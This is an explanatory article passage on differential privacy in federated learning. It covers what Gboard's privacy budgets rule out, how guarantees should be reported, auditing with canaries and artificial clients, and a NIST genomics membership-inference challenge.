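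### What the two budgets rule out

The guarantee assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's data and every model released during training, and who wants to find out whether one particular phone took part. Suppose this attacker starts out 50% sure that it did. With ε = 4.7, seeing the models can multiply the odds by at most e^4.7 ≈ 110, apart from exceptions with a probability of around δ, so the attacker can become at most about 99% sure. With ε = 8.3, the limit is 99.98%.

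On those figures alone, the guarantee seems almost worthless. But Gaussian noise protects people much better than this. The attacker's task is then as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1, where

μ = √(2ρ).

The best strategy is to guess that the phone took part if the number is above μ/2. This guess is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For the two models, μ is about 0.66 and 1.13, so the best attacker is right about 63% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The calculation also covers Gboard's correlated noise, because everything the server releases is computed from sums with independent noise.

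| | ρ = 0.215 | ρ = 0.641 |
|---|---|---|
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Most certainty that ε alone allows, starting from 50% | 99% | 99.98% |
| How often the best attacker is right, starting from 50% | 63% | 71% |
| Participants caught if the attacker wrongly accuses 1% of non-participants | 5% | 12% |
| Chance that the attacker becomes 90% sure of a participant | 1 in 800 | 1 in 12 |
| Chance that the attacker becomes 99% sure of a participant | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 4,200 |

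The readings differ because very different algorithms can have the same ε. Suppose a phone reports one secret bit and flips it 0.9% of the time. This algorithm also has ε ≈ 4.7, even with δ = 0, and an attacker who believes the report will be right 99% of the time. With Gaussian noise, ε describes an outcome that hardly ever happens. The average privacy loss alone would be misleading too, because it hides the rare cases in which someone loses much more privacy, and a system with millions of users will have some of them.

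Most people probably care less about whether their phone took part than about what they typed. Suppose someone often types a random six-digit code. A blind guess is right one time in a million. With ε = 4.7, someone with access to the models could guess the code with a probability of at most about one in 9,000. The calculation for Gaussian noise lowers this limit to about one in 48,000. Both limits hold however often the person typed the code on that phone.

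An attacker may also want to know which of two things a person typed. Swapping one version of a phone's data for another can change the result twice as much as removing the data. That doubles μ, and the best attacker then guesses correctly up to 74% of the time for the newer model and 87% for the older one.

*Beyond Membership* (2025) audited models that had been correctly trained with example-level DP and found more leakage than the stated ε allowed, because that ε covered only adding or removing a record.

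### What a report should state

Part of the problem is that ε depends on the choice of δ. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the model with ρ = 0.215 has an ε of 3.7 instead of 4.7, with no change to its training. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that an algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

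Gomez and colleagues also examined an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. An attacker who wrongly labels 10% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 61% of members, but the model's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone guarantees only a limit of 99.95%. They recommend reporting μ instead, because it described the classifier's guarantee almost exactly and lets readers compare models without agreeing on a δ. However, few people outside the field know what a μ of 0.66 means, and it can describe algorithms that use other kinds of noise less accurately.

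Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, keep the familiar ε scale. They choose a rate of false accusations, calculate how many participants an attacker could correctly identify at that rate, and report the ε that would give the same limit with δ = 0. At a false accusation rate of 1%, the equivalent ε is about 1.6 for the newer Gboard model and 2.5 for the older one.

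Terada and colleagues' main example is the 2020 US census, whose published ε of 19.61 led several researchers to doubt that it protected people adequately. They found that the Census Bureau got this number by converting parts of the budget separately, rounding the results and adding them up. Converting the total ρ of 2.63 in one step with the standard formula gives about 18.2. Their own measure gives 4.25 at a false accusation rate of 1%, and 2.94 at 5%.

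This is a much better guarantee than a reader would expect from 19.61, but it isn't a strong one. With an ε of 4.25, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people whose data wasn't used could still correctly flag up to 70% of those whose data was. The true limit may be lower, since this calculation uses only ρ, not the exact form of the noise.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the same problem in SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy. According to Terada and colleagues, NIST warns there that a single ε with a small δ can greatly overstate what an attacker could achieve. NIST also acknowledges that the complete description, a curve showing the attacker's success at every false-positive rate, is harder to interpret and compare.

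No version of ε shows what the guarantee covers. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), experts named nine kinds of information that a privacy label for differential privacy should contain, much like a nutrition label on food. These include the privacy parameters, the privacy unit, who adds the noise, how useful the results are, and what tests of the system have found.

For a Gboard model, a good report would therefore state that the unit is one device, that the guarantee compares training with and without that device's data, and that the budget covers one training run. It would give ρ for adding up the privacy loss over several runs, ε with its δ for the worst case, and the attacker's success rate for readers unfamiliar with these parameters.

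### Auditing with planted data

A calculated privacy budget is correct only if the software does what the calculation assumes. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one component of Apple's system ran with differential privacy switched off and uploaded data without noise.

An audit tests a claimed ε by attacking the system. If an attack correctly identifies 30% of participants and wrongly flags 1% of non-participants, ε must be at least ln(30/1) ≈ 3.4, ignoring δ and sampling error. This would disprove a claim of ε = 2. It would be consistent with a claim of ε = 8 but wouldn't confirm it, because a better attack might identify more participants.

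Auditors often plant made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data. They check whether the model can complete the canaries, or assigns them a higher probability than similar texts left out of training. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write unusual emails as canaries in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They planted 3,000 of these emails in the Enron collection, ten times each in the main tests, and left out another 3,000 for comparison.

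These canaries were easier to detect than random words, real emails or templates filled with invented personal details. In some tests with example-level DP, they revealed leaks where every older type of canary had shown almost none. An audit with poorly chosen canaries can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

For a user-level audit, the canary has to be a whole user. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, add artificial clients to an ordinary training run:

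1. Each artificial client picks a random direction in the space of model parameters. Whenever it takes part, it sends an update in this direction, as long as the clipping norm allows.
2. After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each client's direction and the final model.
3. For a direction that nobody used in training, the cosine follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of parameters. The auditor compares this with the cosines of the artificial clients and computes an ε from how far apart the two distributions are.

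The method works because random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other and to real users' updates. Each artificial client is therefore a nearly independent test, so one training run can replace the thousands that earlier audits needed. The auditor also doesn't have to know anything about the users' data.

Andrew and colleagues tested this on a model with 4.1 million parameters, trained on posts by 341,000 Stack Overflow users who each took part once. Adding 1,000 artificial clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. To estimate what an attacker who sees every round could learn, they found the round in which each artificial client's direction stood out most.

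| Noise multiplier | Calculated ε | Estimated ε if the attacker sees every round | Estimated ε if the attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

An attacker who sees only the final model learns far less than the calculated ε allows, even with very little noise. But phones receive the intermediate models in ordinary federated learning, so an attacker who controls several phones could collect many of these models. Estimates of the privacy loss also rose sharply when artificial clients took part several times, as many real phones do.

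Andrew and colleagues stress that their estimates are not formal bounds. One of them, 382, is higher than the calculated maximum of 300. In a separate test on images, their method estimated ε at 6.8, while an earlier federated audit, CANIFE, estimated it at 0.88. An attack showed that the true value was at least 1.82, which ruled out CANIFE's figure. The calculated maximum was 34.5, so the true value could be anywhere between 1.82 and 34.5.

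### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The privacy loss an audit can detect depends heavily on what the auditor can see and change. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) audited image classifiers trained from scratch with example-level DP at ε = 8. Even with planted images optimised for the audit, it could show only that ε was at least about 0.4.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, raised this figure to about 6.7 for the same type of network and the same ε. They planted gradients instead of images and read the noisy gradient at every training step. Two earlier methods with the same access, which reduce each canary's result to a yes-or-no guess, had reached 3.3 and 4.7. Agrawal and colleagues use the whole distribution of results.

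The improvement is large enough to catch realistic programming errors. Three such errors were deliberately introduced, each into a system that was supposed to have ε = 8.

| Error | True ε | Lower bound from the new audit |
|---|---|---|
| Noise calculated for half the actual clipping norm | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 16.2 |

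All three lower bounds are above 8, so the audit detected every error. One of the earlier methods detected two of the errors, and the other detected none. Agrawal and colleagues also extended their audit to DP-FTRL, but they protected single examples rather than users. A company would have to run the audit itself or give an auditor access to every training step.

In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited the user-level privacy of Private Evolution, a method for producing synthetic text. Phones vote for the synthetic texts closest to their owners' own, and the server sees only noisy totals. The researchers replaced about 1% of the synthetic texts with ones designed to attract a particular user's votes.

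The calculated ε was 1.695. The best attack on a real user's texts showed an ε of at least 0.68, compared with at least 1.11 for artificial users whose texts were random strings. This suggests that ordinary users are less exposed than the worst case, though a better attack could narrow the gap. Each test took a million simulated trials with the canary user and a million without, which Aketi and colleagues consider too much computation for production systems.

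### The NIST genomics challenge

In 2025 NIST invited researchers to attack federated models trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that did best on the models with weak or no privacy protection. Four clients had trained models to predict the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker acted as a dishonest server that could query each client's model and had one client's help. For each of 73 plants, the attacker had to decide which client, if any, had trained on that plant's record.

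The attack combined the results of seven simpler attacks with the model's prediction error on each record. A separate simulation measured how accurate a jointly trained model would be.

| | No DP | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records assigned correctly (about 26% by chance) | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| One client's records found, with at most 1% false accusations | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the joint model (about 25% by chance) | 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

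At ε = 10, the attack did no better than chance, but the model had also lost most of its usefulness. At ε = 200, the model remained useful and leaked information.

The privacy unit was one record within a client. For human patients with one record each, this would protect each person but wouldn't hide a whole hospital's data. Protecting each of the four clients as a unit would take much more noise, and the lower bound by Esfandiari and colleagues shows that a useful guarantee of accuracy can be impossible at ε = 1 for groups this small. Noise ruined the model even under the weaker, record-level guarantee, so the study is a warning about small federations in general.

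Part of the loss came from the set-up. The server saw each client's model separately, so every client had to add all the noise required to protect its own records. With secure aggregation, four equally large clients could have shared the noise and halved it in the average. The challenge data also had more than 1,000 times as many gene variants as the attacker had records for a client, which makes models memorise easily and learn poorly under noise.

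The numbers are also rough. The second row of the table depends on only 13 records, so each record changes the result by almost eight percentage points. The study also didn't test any budget between 10 and 200, where a usable compromise might exist.

### Is a large ε worth having?

Researchers disagree about whether a budget such as ε = 200 is worth reporting, or even worth adding noise to achieve. As a mathematical limit, it is meaningless because it allows the odds to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits.

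In practice, a little noise can still help. In the Stack Overflow test, noise with a calculated ε of 300 lowered the estimated ε for the final model from 4.60 to 1.97. Andrew and colleagues take this as support for practitioners' observation that a small amount of noise prevents most memorisation. Google's experience with Smart Text Selection, where ε was in the hundreds, suggests the same.

The genomics study shows why such results provide only weak reassurance. Without DP, a simple attack based on prediction error found 92% of one client's records with at most 1% false positives. At ε = 200, it found none, but the combined attack still found 31%. A developer who had tried only the simple attack might have declared the model safe. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call a good audit result "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and recommend formal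 methods as well.

Noise can lower accuracy even when ε is large. With 167 clients per round, noise with a calculated ε of 194 lowered the Stack Overflow model's accuracy from 25.3% to 24.0%.

Adding this noise is reasonable if the realistic alternative is to train without any. But a company that does so should describe it as a defence against the specific attacks it has tested, and name them. At ρ = 0.215, Gboard users have a limit that also holds for attacks nobody has invented yet, provided the software works as described.
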